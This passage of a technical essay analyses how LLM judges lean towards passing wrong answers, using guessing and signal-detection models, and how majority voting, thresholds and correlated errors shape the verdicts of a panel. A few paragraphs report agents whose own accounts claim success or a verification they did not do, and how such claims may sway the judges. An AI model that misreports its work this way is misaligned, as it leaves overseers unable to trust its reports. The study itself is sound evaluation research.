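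The judge's verdicts are also less useful than you would expect from its accuracy. Out of 1,000 comments, it rejects about 37 valid ones and 19 invalid ones, so two thirds of its rejections are wrong. If a developer deletes the rejected comments, the share of invalid comments falls only from 7.5% to 6%.

Leniency also hides differences between the models being judged. Human experts rated 86.5% of GPT-4's comments and 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's as valid. The judge in this example would pass 93.2% and 95.0% of them, shrinking the gap from 8.9 percentage points to 1.9.

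Most of the actual judges tended to overestimate the share of valid comments, but not all did. For comments from Qwen Coder Plus, their estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, while the human figure was 92.8%, so the least accurate estimate was too low.

### What the labels leave open

*Beyond Consensus* calls the pattern "agreeableness", but the experiment cannot show whether the judges were acquiescent. Every judge had to choose between "valid" and "invalid", and nobody reversed the question, so any of the three tilts could have produced these rates.

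The prompt may have added to the effect, because its one worked example of a judged comment was labeled "valid" and it attributed the comments to a teaching assistant, whom a judge might trust. The human standard was also generous. It counted 755 suggestions about code quality and 145 redundant remarks as valid, so a stricter reading of "valid" would have lowered the TPR.

About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, mostly because a judge had misquoted a comment or its line number, or had invented a label such as "partially valid". Repairs reduced this to 3.5%. If verdicts were missing more often for doubtful comments than for clear ones, the published rates would be slightly off, though probably not by enough to matter.

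A more serious problem is that a low TNR can come from poor detection as well as from a tilt. Checking a comment on a faulty program requires understanding what the student intended, what the program does and whether the advice would help. A judge that often fails at this must still label the comments it is unsure about. Two simple models of judgment are meant to separate a judge's ability to assess comments from how it answers when it can't tell.

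### A judge that knows or guesses

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, assume that a judge knows the right verdict with probability k and otherwise guesses. When it guesses, it says "correct" with probability g, whatever the answer is. This gives

TPR = k + (1 − k)g, TNR = k + (1 − k)(1 − g).

Adding the two equations and rearranging gives

k = TPR + TNR − 1, g = (1 − TNR)/(1 − k).

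For the judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, k is 0.21 and g is 0.75/0.79, or about 0.95. It identifies the right verdict for 21% of answers and guesses on the rest, guessing "correct" about 95% of the time on those. The judge is both poor at detection and lenient. With the same k and even guessing, its TPR and TNR would each be about 60%.

The model also predicts the error in a raw pass rate. If a share θ of the answers is correct, the judge passes kθ + (1 − k)g of them, which exceeds θ by (1 − k)(g − θ). The pass rate is therefore too high when θ is below g and too low when θ is above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same reversal in terms of the two error rates. In this example the reversal happens at 95%, which is why the judge slightly underrated Claude 3 Opus.

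Thakur and colleagues applied the model to 11 judges, all now old, that marked answers to 400 trivia questions using reference answers. Ten of the 11 had a g well above 0.5. GPT-4 Turbo had a k of 0.87 and a g of 0.69. Llama 2 70B had a k of 0.66 and almost always guessed "correct" (g = 0.99).

The exception was JudgeLM-7B, whose published g of 0.19 would make it very harsh. That value is probably a mistake. With it and a k of 0.68, JudgeLM-7B should have passed about 54% of the answers, but according to the scores in the same paper, it passed an average of 75%, while humans accepted 70%. Those scores imply a g of about 0.85.

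A bigger weakness is the assumption that errors are random guesses. In a sample of answers from one model, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of those that named the wrong person or thing but only 34% of those that were incomplete, such as "December" for "December 20". The human guidelines counted incomplete answers as wrong. GPT-4 Turbo may have detected that they were incomplete and accepted them anyway, in which case it was applying a looser standard rather than guessing.

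### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, treats doubt as a matter of degree. Each answer gives the judge some evidence that it is correct, and the judge passes the answer if the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence follows one bell curve for correct answers and another, centred lower, for wrong answers. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them.

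*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which can be written in terms of TPR and TNR as

d′ = z(TPR) + z(TNR), c = −½[z(TPR) − z(TNR)].

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.975) = 1.96. The judge is lenient if c is negative and strict if c is positive.

With a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, the two positions are 1.75 and −0.67, so sensitivity is about 1.1 and the criterion about −1.2. The threshold is so low that a typical wrong answer exceeds it. With the threshold at the midpoint, the same judge would catch 70% of the wrong answers instead of 25%, but would also reject 30% of the correct ones.

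Whether a low threshold is a fault depends on the data and on how bad each kind of mistake is. With 7.5% invalid comments, moving the threshold to the midpoint would lower accuracy from 91% to 70%. Accuracy is highest at a threshold of about −2.3, where the judge would catch only 4% of the invalid comments. The actual threshold of −1.2 would be best for a developer who considered passing an invalid comment 3.3 times as bad as rejecting a valid one. Someone who uses the judge to find rare but serious errors would want a much stricter threshold.

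The two models can disagree about which judge is better at telling right from wrong.

| Judge | Knows the verdict (k) | Guesses "valid" (g) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 96%, TNR 25% | 21% | 95% | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (TPR 83.8%, TNR 53.5%) | 37% | 74% | 1.07 | −0.45 |

Under the guessing model, Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches the correct verdict without guessing far more often than the other judge, but under signal detection theory it is no more sensitive and has a higher threshold. One pair of rates per judge is not enough to show which account is right. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends asking for confidence ratings, because each level of confidence acts as another threshold and gives another pair of rates. If the judge mostly guesses, TPR plus TNR should stay constant as the threshold moves, whereas if the evidence is graded, the sum should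 be highest near the midpoint. The formulas above also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which the ratings would test.

### Other tasks and newer judges

Judges are often lenient towards agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer or the web. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models decide whether agents had completed web and desktop tasks, and compared their verdicts with those of checking programs. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs by computer-using agents. Human reviewers rated 43% of the runs successful.

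Other judges are too harsh. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with those of two humans. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed only 0.9%.

The last two columns of the table apply the formulas above to the published rates.

| Task | Judge | TPR (%) | TNR (%) | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web and desktop tasks (Andrade and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 mini | 96 | 40 | 1.5 | −1.00 |
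| | GPT-5 | 86 | 78 | 1.9 | −0.15 |
| Computer use (*OSReward*) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 2.8 | −0.55 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 2.6 | −0.06 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9 | 87.2 | 2.0 | +0.13 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 73.0 | 92.2 | 2.0 | +0.40 |
| Legal answers (*Beyond Case Law*) | not named | 85 | 97 | 2.9 | +0.41 |

Most of the 27 judges in *OSReward* were lenient. For all judges combined, wrong passes outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and two thirds of all errors were passes for tasks the agent had not finished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at least as sensitive as Claude Opus 4.8, so its lower accuracy was apparently due to its lower threshold for passing a task.

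Leniency was worse on a subset of 284 hard runs, most of which had divided the human reviewers. GPT-4o's TNR fell from 69.0% to 17.2%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, 69.7%, but 70% of these runs were failures, so a program that rejected every run would have scored about the same. Accuracy overstates how well a harsh judge performs on this subset, just as it overstated how well a lenient judge performed when most answers were correct.

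The newest judges still differ in how many of their errors are wrong answers passed as correct. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark 600 answers to very difficult questions, with the right answers supplied. Average accuracy was 96.5%. On a subset of 124 items where at least 90%, but not all, of the judge set-ups agreed, wrong passes made up 0% of the errors by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% of those by Gemini 3.7 Flash.

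These shares are not comparable across datasets, because they depend on the proportion of wrong answers in each. The judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% would have a share of 60% on the programming comments and 95% on an evenly balanced set. The ten judges can be compared fairly with each other, since they all marked the same answers. The labels are less reliable, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the judges' own verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the set-ups agreed.

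### When judges are too harsh

In *Beyond Case Law*, the model judging legal answers often rejected accurate but incomplete answers that the human reviewers accepted. GPT-4 Turbo, judging trivia answers, accepted incomplete answers that humans rejected. A judge that behaves the same way in two studies can therefore look lenient in one and harsh in the other if the humans treat incomplete answers differently.

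Jin and Chen's results showed that code reviewers also tend to be harsh. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, judges most often rejected working code because of a fault or omission they had invented, which accounted for 33% of the wrong rejections. Another 19% came from misreading a statement in the code. In a few cases the judge was right and the tests had missed a real bug.

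In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed the judges' criterion but kept the answers the same. An assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a user's requirements or failed to meet one. Five judges saw the recommendation, the relevant customer reviews and, in some conditions, an account of how the assistant had checked its choice. When the recommendation was wrong, the most elaborate account included a claim that the assistant had verified the requirement the restaurant failed to meet.

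The judges caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations in every condition, but the account made them reject more of the correct ones, 60% instead of 39%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, and the criterion, with the sign convention used here, rose from +0.94 to +1.58. Sensitivity stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. These sensitivity figures are imprecise because z changes steeply when a rate is close to 100%, but they don't suggest that the judges became worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

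The effect varied by model. Qwen3-Next 80B's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose only from 22% to 30%.

Much of this harshness arose because the reviews did not say which restaurant they were about. Judges gave this as the reason for about 60% of their wrong rejections. When Chen and colleagues added the names, judges stopped giving that reason, and Qwen's rate fell from 96% to 65%. In many of the remaining rejections, judges treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed that the restaurant met it.

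A judge's ignorance of the subject explains less of its error. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a judge could pass an answer only if it was certain that the answer was fully correct. The judge also answered the same questions itself. Where it rejected a correct answer, it got the question right in 81% of cases with one model's answers and 67% with another's. Where it accepted a correct answer, the figures were 96% and 93%. Not knowing the answer made the judge more likely to reject a correct one, but most of its wrong rejections were on questions it could answer.

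### Possible causes of leniency

One proposed cause is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Andrade and colleagues, like Sühr and colleagues, point to training on human ratings, which may teach models to confuse truth with what pleases a rater. Neither study tests this explanation.

The idea also fits some of the evidence badly. The judges of programming comments were assessing a teaching assistant's work, so passing it was not an obvious way to please the user. In Apostolakis and colleagues' engineering test, students asked about their own flawed work, yet newer models passed that work only 1% of the time. A direct test would compare one model before and after training on human ratings. Another test would keep the answer the same and change only who wrote it and what verdict the user hoped for.

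Favouritism towards a model's own work does not fully explain the leniency either. Andrade and colleagues found leniency in judges made by different companies than the agents. Gemini 3.7 Flash is a less clear case, because the answers it marked came from another Gemini model. The leniency also persisted when Andrade and colleagues reworded or shuffled the labels, which counts against a simple preference for the word "success".

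Sun, Cheng and colleagues attribute judges' leniency to the agent's own account of its work, which may end by claiming success. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, compared with 5–7% for changes to the screenshots. This shows that judges rely on the text, but not that it makes them lenient. Accuracy also fell by 7.2 points without the text. A better test would remove only the claim of success. Andrade and colleagues' judges were lenient even though they saw no text written by the agents. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, false claims did not hide errors when a review plainly contradicted the claims. Perhaps such claims matter mainly when the judge would have to search for contrary evidence.

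Judges may also pass wrong answers because they do not apply what they know about the task. To test this, Andrade and colleagues asked each judge to describe what success would look like before it saw what the agent had done. GPT-4.1 mini's TNR rose from 40% to 65%, while its TPR fell from 96% to 92%. Its sensitivity, as defined above, rose from 1.5 to 1.8 and its criterion moved from −1.0 to −0.5, so the extra step improved detection somewhat and also made the judge stricter. GPT-5 had been only slightly lenient, and the step removed that leniency.

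The choice of labels also affects how often a judge passes wrong answers. In one comparison on web tasks, the judge could answer "success", "partial success" or "failure", and the last two counted as rejections. Its TNR was 47%, compared with 36% when it could answer only "success" or "failure". The TPR was 90% in both cases. Without the middle option, the judge apparently passed some runs that it would have called partly successful. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, detailed prompts also reduced the share of errors that were wrong passes, from 81% to 52%, while the amount of reasoning made almost no difference.

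Models may be lenient in some cases because they treat an error as less serious than human graders do. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' marks for 224 mathematics exam answers with those of expert graders. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two or more points on 64 answers. In 26 of these, it differed from the experts on the severity of an error, and it often gave partial credit that the marking scheme did not allow. In another 20, it penalized gaps in the logic too lightly. Two human graders who used the same scheme on 50 answers never differed by two or more points.

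Finally, a judge may expect most answers to be correct. It would then pass doubtful answers, and the expectation would matter more when the judge could tell less from the answer itself. This would fit Andrade and colleagues' finding that leniency was greatest in weak judges and towards strong agents, whose failures are presumably harder to spot. An experimenter could test this explanation by telling the judge that half of the answers are wrong, without changing the answers. If the expectation is the cause, the judge's criterion should rise and its sensitivity should stay the same.

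## What majority voting does to a shared tilt

Developers often replace a single judge with a panel and take the majority verdict, hoping the judges' mistakes will cancel out. But a panel of lenient judges can reject fewer wrong answers than any one of its members would alone, even if no judge sees another's verdict.

### The jury theorem, one class at a time

The argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. Each member of a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. If the members' verdicts are right or wrong independently of each other, and each is right with the same probability p > ½, then the probability of a correct majority rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches 1. For n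 members it is

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than n/2,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of n. Nine judges that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 98% of the time.

If p is below ½, adding votes makes a correct majority less likely, and its probability approaches zero. List, in *Collective Wisdom*, calls this the reverse of the theorem.

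A judge's overall accuracy can be well above one half while its TNR is far below one half. The usual form of the theorem therefore requires jurors to be right more than half the time both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) spells out this stricter condition. The votes need only be independent given the true state.

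Majority voting raises the TPR if each judge passes more than half of the correct answers, and raises the TNR if each judge rejects more than half of the wrong ones. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) points out that when only one of these conditions holds, the majority becomes always right in one class and always wrong in the other as the number of judges grows.

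### Nine lenient judges

Suppose that nine judges each have a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, roughly the rates in *Beyond Consensus*, and that their errors are independent within each class. The majority rejects a wrong answer if at least five judges do. The probability of this is

Σ C(9, i) · 0.25ⁱ · 0.75⁹⁻ⁱ, for i from 5 to 9, = 0.049.

The panel rejects only 4.9% of wrong answers, although each member rejects 25%. It accepts all but about one in 90,000 correct answers.

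The developer would not notice the problem by measuring accuracy. If 7.5% of the answers are wrong, accuracy rises from 90.7% for one judge to 92.9% for the majority, mainly because the panel no longer rejects correct answers. If 40% are wrong, the majority would be less accurate than a single judge, at 62.0% against 67.6%. Marshall and colleagues' conditions imply that a very large panel of these judges is less accurate than one member whenever fewer than 86% of the answers are correct.

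The loss is easier to see when people have to check whatever the judges pass. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calculate how many answers a human must review for each correct one that survives the filter. If θ is the share of correct answers, the number is

1 + (1 − θ)(1 − TNR) / (θ · TPR).

If only one solution in ten is correct, as might happen with hard research problems, a reviewer with no judge has to check 10 solutions on average to find a correct one. Using one judge from the example reduces this to 8.0, but using the majority vote of nine reduces it only to 9.6.

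A lean that makes sense for one judge can be harmful when a whole panel shares it. In one of Marshall and colleagues' simulations, 70% of cases are of one kind and both types of error are equally bad. Each individual does best by leaning towards the common kind. By their formulas, it is then right in about 91% of the common cases and 36% of the rare ones, for an overall accuracy of 75%. A large group of such individuals voting by simple majority is right only 70% of the time.

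### How many rejections should be enough

The nine judges' votes contain more information than the majority verdict. The table gives the panel's results when the developer changes the number of votes needed to reject an answer. The last two columns assume 1,000 answers, 75 of them wrong.

| Rejections needed | TPR (%) | TNR (%) | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
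| 1 | 69.3 | 92.5 | 284 | 6 |
| 2 | 95.2 | 70.0 | 44 | 23 |
| 3 | 99.6 | 39.9 | 4 | 45 |
| 4 | 99.97 | 16.6 | 0 | 63 |
| 5 (majority) | 99.999 | 4.9 | 0 | 71 |
| One judge alone | 96.0 | 25.0 | 37 | 56 |

With a threshold of two rejections, the panel catches almost three times as many wrong answers as a single judge, and its TPR is less than one point lower. A threshold of three produces the fewest total errors, but a threshold of two is better for a developer who considers passing a wrong answer at least 1.8 times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

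The low thresholds work because a rejection from a lenient judge is strong evidence. On average, 2.25 judges reject each wrong answer, compared with 0.36 for each correct one. Of the answers that six judges pass and three reject, 82% are wrong, yet a majority vote passes them all.

A close vote among unbiased judges is quite different. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time whichever option is correct. If they split eight to six, the majority still has an 84.5% chance of being right.

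Marshall and colleagues' general rule is to set the share of votes needed to pass an answer between the share of judges that pass a typical wrong answer and the share that pass a typical correct one. Here those shares are 75% and 96%, so the developer should set the threshold for rejecting an answer somewhere between 4% and 25% of the judges. With any fixed threshold inside this range, the TPR and TNR both approach 100% as the panel grows. With 101 such judges and a threshold of 13 rejections, both would exceed 99%.

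Requiring unanimity to pass an answer is not a general solution. *Group knowledge and group rationality* (List, 2005) shows that in a large group, a unanimity rule almost eliminates false acceptances but makes it almost certain that a correct answer will be rejected. The rule rejects three in ten correct answers in the nine-judge example, and would reject 87% with 50 judges.

The best threshold also depends on the direction of the tilt. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the verifiers that developers use in training, finds that model-based ones mostly lean towards accepting answers. But in a test where the wrong answers were artificial corruptions, one verifier, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 39.2% of correct answers and passed only 2.0% of wrong ones. Suppose nine independent judges had these rates. With the two-rejection rule, the panel would pass only 8% of correct answers. Under majority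 voting, it would pass 75%. If the developer required seven rejections, the panel would pass 98% of correct answers and still reject 99.9% of wrong ones.

A developer therefore needs some answers already known to be right or wrong to set the threshold. *Beyond Consensus* used such answers to choose a "minority veto", which rejects an answer if at least four of 14 judges reject it.

### Voting on steps instead of whole answers

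A panel can also be harsh because a judge has many chances to object. List considers a conclusion that is true only if all its premises are true. The same structure applies to a solution that is correct only if every step is correct.

Suppose a judge assesses each step correctly 90% of the time, whether the step is sound or not, and passes a solution only if every step looks sound. It then passes a sound seven-step solution with probability 0.9⁷, or 48%. Because this is slightly below one half, a majority vote of nine such judges passes it less often, 45% of the time.

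List's remedy is to vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results. If the nine judges vote on each step separately, the majority is right about a given step 99.9% of the time, and the panel passes 99.4% of the sound solutions. It also catches a single wrong step 99.9% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent between judges and between steps, but the order of the calculation matters even when they are not fully independent, because combining the steps first can push each judge's accuracy below one half before the vote.

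### Opposite tilts

Now suppose some judges are as harsh as the others are lenient, with a TPR of 25% and a TNR of 96%. The table shows the majority verdicts of three panels of nine judges, whose errors are again independent within each class.

| Panel | Average TPR of members (%) | Average TNR of members (%) | Majority's TPR (%) | Majority's TNR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 lenient | 96 | 25 | 99.999 | 4.9 |
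| 7 lenient, 2 harsh | 80 | 41 | 99.9 | 23.0 |
| 5 lenient, 4 harsh | 64 | 57 | 93.5 | 70.1 |

With an ordinary majority vote, the panel split five to four does about as well as nine lenient judges using the two-rejection rule. A panel split seven to two is too unbalanced and still rejects fewer wrong answers than one of its lenient members would alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that members of a large panel need to be competent only on average. Applied to each class, this means the average TPR and the average TNR must both be above one half. With the rates in this example, between about 35% and 65% of the judges would have to be harsh, so one or two harsh models on a mostly lenient panel are not enough.

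Cancelling a tilt also does not give the panel any ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. A judge that passes every answer and one that rejects every answer cancel exactly, leaving the decision to the rest of the panel. If every judge is one of these two types, the majority verdict is the same for every answer.

Opposite tilts can come from the questions as well as from the models. Mixing positively and negatively worded questions within a panel might balance a shared preference for "yes", but not shared leniency.

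### Errors on the same answers

So far, the judges' errors have been independent within each class. Real judges may also fail on the same particular answers, perhaps because they learned the same misconception or because the prompt contains a misleading reference answer. Keeping the judges from seeing each other's verdicts does not prevent this. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of economists who never communicate but all rely on the same misleading bank data. Their forecasts may be independent given the data, but across forecasting problems they tend to be right or wrong together.

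Their numerical example shows how this limits voting. Each person is right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on difficult ones, and half of the problems are difficult. An individual is therefore right 74% of the time on average. The majority vote of a very large group is almost always right on easy problems and almost always wrong on difficult ones, so its accuracy falls to 50%. Adding voters only helps with problems that they usually get right individually.

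A beta-binomial model describes cases between full independence and identical verdicts. Each answer has its own probability of being misjudged, drawn from a beta distribution, and the judges err independently given that probability. The more this probability varies between answers, the more strongly the judges' errors are correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used this model to predict the accuracy of juries made up of repeated votes by one language model, to within two percentage points. Larger juries barely helped, with the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B rising from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

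The next table shows the model's results for nine lenient judges and for nine judges with no tilt whose TPR and TNR are both 80%. Each cell gives the panel's TPR, then its TNR.

| Correlation within each class | Lenient, majority (%) | Lenient, two rejections (%) | No tilt, majority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.999 / 4.9 | 95.2 / 70.0 | 98 / 98 |
| 0.4 | 97.4 / 21.0 | 92.1 / 45.3 | 84 / 84 |
| 1 (identical verdicts) | 96 / 25 | 96 / 25 | 80 / 80 |

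When the judges have no tilt, correlated errors reduce voting's benefit equally in both classes. When the judges are lenient, correlation makes majority voting less harmful, because judges outvote each other less when they agree more often. But correlation also makes lowering the threshold less effective, since that helps only if different judges catch different errors.

The real panel in *Beyond Consensus* seems to lie between these extremes. Its majority vote had a TNR of 19.2%, whereas a majority vote of 14 independent judges with TNRs of 25% would have had a TNR of only about 4%.

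Correlation also explains why asking one model many times soon stops helping. More votes give a more precise estimate of how often the model rejects a particular answer, but if the model rarely detects the error in that answer, the estimate settles at a low value. Nie and colleagues found that the true negative rate levelled off as the number of votes grew, at every limit they set on false rejections. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

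They got better results by changing the task. One part of their system proposes specific errors in a mathematical solution, and another checks whether each proposed error is real and serious. On a set of competition problems, using gpt-oss-120b and rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions, this raised the TNR from 38.4% with ordinary voting to 70.4%.

### The effective number of judges

Researchers sometimes summarise a panel's correlation as an effective number of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses

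effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. To calculate φ, the researcher records a 1 for each wrong verdict and a 0 for each right one, correlates the records of every pair of judges, and averages the results.

The formula comes from survey sampling. The average of k equally variable quantities with correlation φ varies as much as the average of the smaller number of independent ones that the formula gives. Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent judges if φ is 0 and to one if φ is 1. If φ is positive and stays the same as the developer adds judges, the equivalent number of independent judges cannot exceed 1/φ.

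For the nine lenient judges with 7.5% wrong answers, the calculation is:

- One judge is wrong on 0.925 × 0.04 + 0.075 × 0.75 = 9.3% of answers.
- Two judges are both wrong on 0.925 × 0.04² + 0.075 × 0.75² = 4.4% of answers. If their errors were independent over the whole set, this would be 0.9%.
- φ is therefore (0.0437 − 0.0933²) / (0.0933 × 0.9067), or about 0.41.
- The effective number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.41), or about 2.1.

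Yet the judges' errors are independent within each class. They are correlated overall only because all nine judges make most of their errors on wrong answers. When one judge errs, the answer is more likely to be wrong, and the other judges are more likely to have passed it too.

The nine judges without a tilt also have an effective number of about 2.1 when their correlation is 0.4. Majority voting raises their TNR from 80% to 84% but lowers the lenient panel's from 25% to 4.9%. The effective number is about the same in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to predict whether voting will bring a small gain or a large loss in one class.

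It also hides the direction of a shared tilt. When judges have the same rates and are independent within each class,

φ = θ(1 − θ)(TPR − TNR)² / [e(1 − e)],

where e is the overall error rate. Because the difference between TPR and TNR is squared, its sign disappears. Nine harsh judges with the two rates swapped, on a set with 7.5% correct answers, would have exactly the same φ and the same effective number.

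The effective number of judges also depends on the share of answers that are wrong. The same lenient panel has 4.8 effective judges if 1% of the answers are wrong, 2.1 if 7.5% are wrong and 1.7 if half are. With 7.5% wrong answers, the mixed panel of five lenient and four harsh judges has 9.2 effective judges, more than its nine members, because errors by lenient and harsh judges are negatively correlated. The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated, which is far from true of a mixed panel.

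### Separating a shared tilt from shared mistakes

Calculating φ separately for correct and wrong answers shows where the correlation comes from. In the lenient panel, two judges both reject 0.16% (0.04²) of the correct answers and both pass 56.25% (0.75²) of the wrong ones, as they would if they judged independently within each class. The correlation is therefore zero in both classes, and the effective number is nine.

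More generally, the covariance between the errors of judges j and k has three parts:

cov(j, k) = θ · covᶜ(j, k) + (1 − θ) · covʷ(j, k) + θ(1 − θ)(TPRⱼ − TNRⱼ)(TPRₖ − TNRₖ).

The covariances within correct and within wrong answers, marked by the superscripts c and w, measure how often the two judges fail on the same particular answers. The last part comes from the difference between the classes. It is positive if both judges have the higher error rate in the same class and negative if in opposite classes. Reporting each judge's TPR and TNR alongside the correlations within each class gives the direction and strength of what the judges share.

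If a developer finds little correlation within the classes, a better threshold should help a great deal. If the correlation within a class is strong, the judges are missing the same errors, and the panel needs different kinds of judges or evidence.

Sasahara and colleagues warn that positively dependent advisers can be unanimously wrong more often than independent ones. In the lenient example, all nine judges are wrong on about 0.6% of answers, while nine judges with the same overall error rate but independent errors would all be wrong on about one answer in two billion. The low true negative rate alone produces these unanimous failures, so they are not evidence of a shared misconception.

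Even within a class, some wrong answers are harder to recognise than others, so the judges' errors are correlated even if they share no misconception. Kohli allows for this by also grouping items by how much human annotators disagreed about them. For each judge and group, Kohli estimates how often the judge gives each label when a particular label is right. A simulation then draws the judges' votes independently at these rates and predicts the accuracy of the majority. The rates already include any tilt, so a gap between the predicted and actual accuracy must come from something else.

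In Kohli's panel, which sorted pairs of sentences by their logical relation, the effective number was 2.18 overall and between 1.85 and 2.40 within each true class. A shared tilt towards one label could not explain most of that correlation.

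## Whether panels of different models share a tilt

Majority voting strengthens a tilt that most judges on a panel share and can cancel one that only a minority has. Judges from several companies do not seem to share a general lean towards "yes" or "no", but they often share a tendency to be lenient. Even when they are not lenient overall, they can accept the same wrong answers.

### Leans towards "yes" and "no"

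Of the 14 judges that Hwang and colleagues tested with paired questions, seven had positive acquiescence scores and seven had negative ones. The average was −1.3 points, but nearly all of that was due to Qwen 2.5 3B. The other 13 judges averaged −0.04, which is evidence against a strong lean shared by all models.

A panel from one family can still share a lean. The four LLaMA judges averaged +1.5 points and the four OpenAI judges −0.9, while all eight together averaged +0.3. These are averages of individual verdicts, and a majority vote may behave differently. Suppose one judge consistently calls an answer correct, another consistently calls it incorrect, and a third says "yes" both when asked if it is correct and when asked if it is incorrect. The majority then says "yes" to both questions because of the third judge's lean. If the first two judges had agreed, that lean would not have changed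 the verdict.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* covers more families, but its models answered logic questions instead of judging other models' answers. The table shows how many models leaned each way in the two studies.

| Family | Paired questions: "yes" / "no" | Logic questions: "yes" / "no" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 / 4 | 0 / 3 |
| Llama | 4 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
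| Qwen | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Gemma 3 | – | 4 / 1 |
| Gemma 4 | – | 0 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 3 / 0 |
| Claude | – | 1 / 1 |
| Aya | – | 2 / 0 |
| Mistral and Granite, one model each | – | 1 / 1 |
| Total | 7 / 7 | 15 / 14 |

The even split in the first study is weak evidence about families in general, because only LLaMA and OpenAI leaned in a consistent direction. If three quarters of all families leaned towards "no", two families chosen at random would still lean in opposite directions 37.5% of the time, compared with 50% if families were evenly divided. Also, two of the seven leans towards "yes" were only 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

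The logic benchmark gives better evidence that the direction of the tilt varies between model families. But developers choose judges for their ability, and the strongest models in the benchmark were less evenly divided. Nine of the 29 models were right more than half the time both when the correct answer was "yes" and when it was "no". Seven of these nine leaned towards "no", compared with seven of the other 20.

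The questions may explain much of this. Eight of the nine strongest models leaned towards "yes" on valid inferences, and all nine leaned towards "no" on invalid ones, where "no" can be a defensible answer to both versions of the question. A panel of these models would lean the same way on each kind of item, even though none of them has a fixed preference for one word.

Models can also share a lean on a particular task. On Braun's English legal questions, four models from Meta, Mistral and Google all leaned towards "yes" by 10 to 15 points, as recalculated earlier from the "agree" and "disagree" wordings. Combining those four in a panel would have cancelled little of the lean. Some of it, though, may have come from the models overlooking the word "disagree".

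### How wording can mislead a whole panel

No published study appears to have asked a panel both polarities of a question and compared its majority verdicts. Hwang and colleagues' data would allow this comparison, since all 14 judges assessed the same items. A researcher would take the majority verdict under each wording, then calculate the inconsistency rate and acquiescence score as for a single judge.

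The logic benchmark allows a related calculation. The table gives the accuracy of three models from different companies on the benchmark's questions negated with a prefix and on those negated with a separate "not".

| Model | "incorrect" or "invalid" (%) | "not correct" or "not valid" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6 | 13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 17.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 66.6 | 26.3 |
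| Majority of the three | at least 61 | at most 29 |

The limits in the last row hold however the models' errors overlap. The majority is right only when at least two of the three models are right, so its accuracy can be at most half the sum of their accuracies. The same limit applies to error rates. With a separate "not", the three accuracies add up to 57.5%, so the majority can be right on at most 29% of the questions. With the prefix, the error rates add up to 77.3%, so the majority can be wrong on at most 39%.

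These three models are among the most affected by the change, but 25 of the 29 did worse with the separate "not". Adding models from other companies would not help much if those models also treated the question as a request for agreement. However, the 29-model comparison is between two negative wordings, so it does not measure the effect of polarity.

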